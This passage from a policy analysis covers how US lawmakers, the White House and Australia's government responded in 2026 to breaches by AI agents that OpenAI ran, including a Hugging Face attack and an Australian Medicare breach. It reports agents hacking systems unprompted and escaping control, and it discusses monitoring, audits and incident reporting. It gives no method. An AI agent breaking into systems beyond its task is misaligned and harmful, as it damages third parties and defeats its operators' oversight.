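The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to people who run AI agents and to the agents' developers, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage by hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable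 safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them.

Liability is not on the ladder of instruments because it adds no duty to test a model, publish a plan or wait for permission. But Murphy wants executives to "face prison time", and unlike damages, that threat does not depend on the company's wealth.

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion in which legal experts noted that criminal liability usually requires a particular state of mind. They warned against assuming that a developer meant to commit a crime just because its agent committed one. The attack on Hugging Face would be one of the easier cases, since OpenAI both built and ran the agents. The dispute would be over whether the company had isolated and monitored them well enough and acted quickly once it knew about the attack. Blame would be harder to assign if several parties had modified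 a downloadable model.

A conservative writer objected that liability punishes the wrong party. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares the bill to making car manufacturers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison works for a criminal who tells an agent to break into a bank, but it fits the 2026 incidents poorly, because no user told the agents to break in and the developer was itself running them.

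A more serious worry is that the threat of prosecution and heavy penalties could make companies search less carefully for breaches, unless the law gives some credit for reporting them promptly. OpenAI discovered the Australian breach by searching its own records, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have noticed it otherwise.

The break-ins gave Hawley a better example and a new co-sponsor, but the position in his bill was hardly new. In September 2025, he and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let the people they harm sue the developer, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Their main concern was teenagers harmed by chatbots. That same week, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing of frontier models, a much stricter measure than the liability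 Hawley emphasized a year later.

Other Republicans on the panel did not follow him. Rick Scott of Florida talked about the Chinese Communist Party, and Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the country must "continue to innovate". Democrats wanted more than the administration was offering, as they generally had before. Andy Kim of New Jersey said that voluntary measures could not protect critical infrastructure (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Chris Painter, who leads METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and safeguards, and several senators supported the request.

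On 7 October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). The same day, Maria Cantwell published her framework, which includes a reporting duty for escaped agents. By early December Congress had passed none of these proposals.

Investigations need fewer votes than legislation. In September, Hawley opened one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported, and he later said Altman had declined to appear before the Senate. At the end of the month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have caused it.

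More investigations are likely once Democrats take over both chambers in January. They plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to Lau and colleagues. In November the Leadership Now Project, which represents some business leaders, called for more than disclosure, including mandatory incident reporting, liability rules, and government authority to halt the release of models that carry catastrophic risks.

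### The White House accord and the task force

President Trump answered the executives' warnings in mid-September by posting that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported.

Two weeks later he had lunch with technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Their companies promised four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring sets out:

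1. Internal controls that monitor models in training and in use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes them if they don't.
3. An independent outside auditor who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the work and receives the reports.

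The first layer deals directly with the break-ins and applies during training, which Europe's AI Act covers only partly. The third layer nominally reaches the audit rung of the ladder. But the auditor checks whether the company's own controls operate properly, so weak controls could pass, and the reports go to the company's board. The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

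The accord is therefore voluntary, like the commitments President Biden obtained in 2023. Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign it because it does not address their disagreement about pacing. According to the accord, turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", which is more than the administration had offered in March. But Trump has also ruled out federal regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

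On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, who had helped stop the first version of Trump's June order on voluntary reviews, takes part from outside. The group's charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking, and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times. It also covers the consequences of excessive regulation.

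Clayton's language became firmer within two weeks. He first told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Cybernews, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*). By 16 October, the Super Intelligence Force was telling companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The next day, Clayton said on television that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and wanted to know that "we're requiring" frontier companies to address harms. He said of a product that hacks a website, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

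No federal law on frontier AI required such reporting. Clayton was describing a rule that his group was only considering, and El Cronista notes that nothing published about the force gives it a role in enforcing the accord. Still, mandatory reporting would be a real change in how the government oversees frontier AI, and it might not need an act of Congress. A Trump order compelling companies to report would partly restore the duty in Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

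The force has 120 days to send its findings to Trump, so they are due in February 2027, after the new Congress has met. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether it would protect anyone or was an exercise in public relations.

Trump himself had moved little by November. His remarks in Shenzhen and on NBC went no further than minimal safeguards.

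### What Australia did

Australia had a plan for AI law before anyone there knew of the breach. In July, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* announced a new Office of AI and national standards for AI training and large data centers, to become law early in 2027. Safety was one requirement, alongside energy and water. On 20 August, parliament set up a joint committee to study AI, focusing on innovation, productivity and living standards, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The breach gave both the plan and the committee another subject to address.

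The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon began his evidence on 6 October with an apology. Altman had declined to attend. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that six days later the committee, which has members from government and opposition, advised Albanese to place independent experts inside the leading AI companies and to make early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. That condition comes close to licensing, though only for models trained in the country.

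On 10 November Albanese announced that frontier companies operating in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents rapidly. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, one was to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm, which would apply to a company that took no reasonable steps to avoid damage done by its model.

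Of the actors here, Albanese's government most clearly changed its policy instrument, moving from broad standards, in which safety was one item among several, to compulsory reporting and outside evaluation with penalties. None of these new requirements was in force by early December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting rule and sets no start date.

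Emails and messages published on 23 November make it possible to estimate what a reporting duty would have achieved. The dates below are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| Stage | Period in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
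| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have cut the middle stage from 29 days to three. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. The government was partly responsible for the last nine days of delay, although OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public. Albanese said the standards would specify a proper channel, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

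OpenAI will probably not face any penalty for the breach. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law. The police, however, told the inquiry that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Evaluators would get "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Regulators could not penalize a company using certain information it had to hand over about possible unauthorized activity, but they could penalize it based on their own investigation. This protection addresses much of the worry that liability makes companies afraid to look for problems, and the Hawley–Murphy bill could adopt it.

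The Australian government remained as eager to have the companies in the country. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that Australia could not run away from AI and had to engage with the developers to shape it. Companies that train models abroad are harder to supervise. The committee suggests that they could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, which would depend on other governments being willing to check them. The proposed regulator would cover companies that operate in Australia, but a company's agent can enter an Australian website even if the company does no business there.
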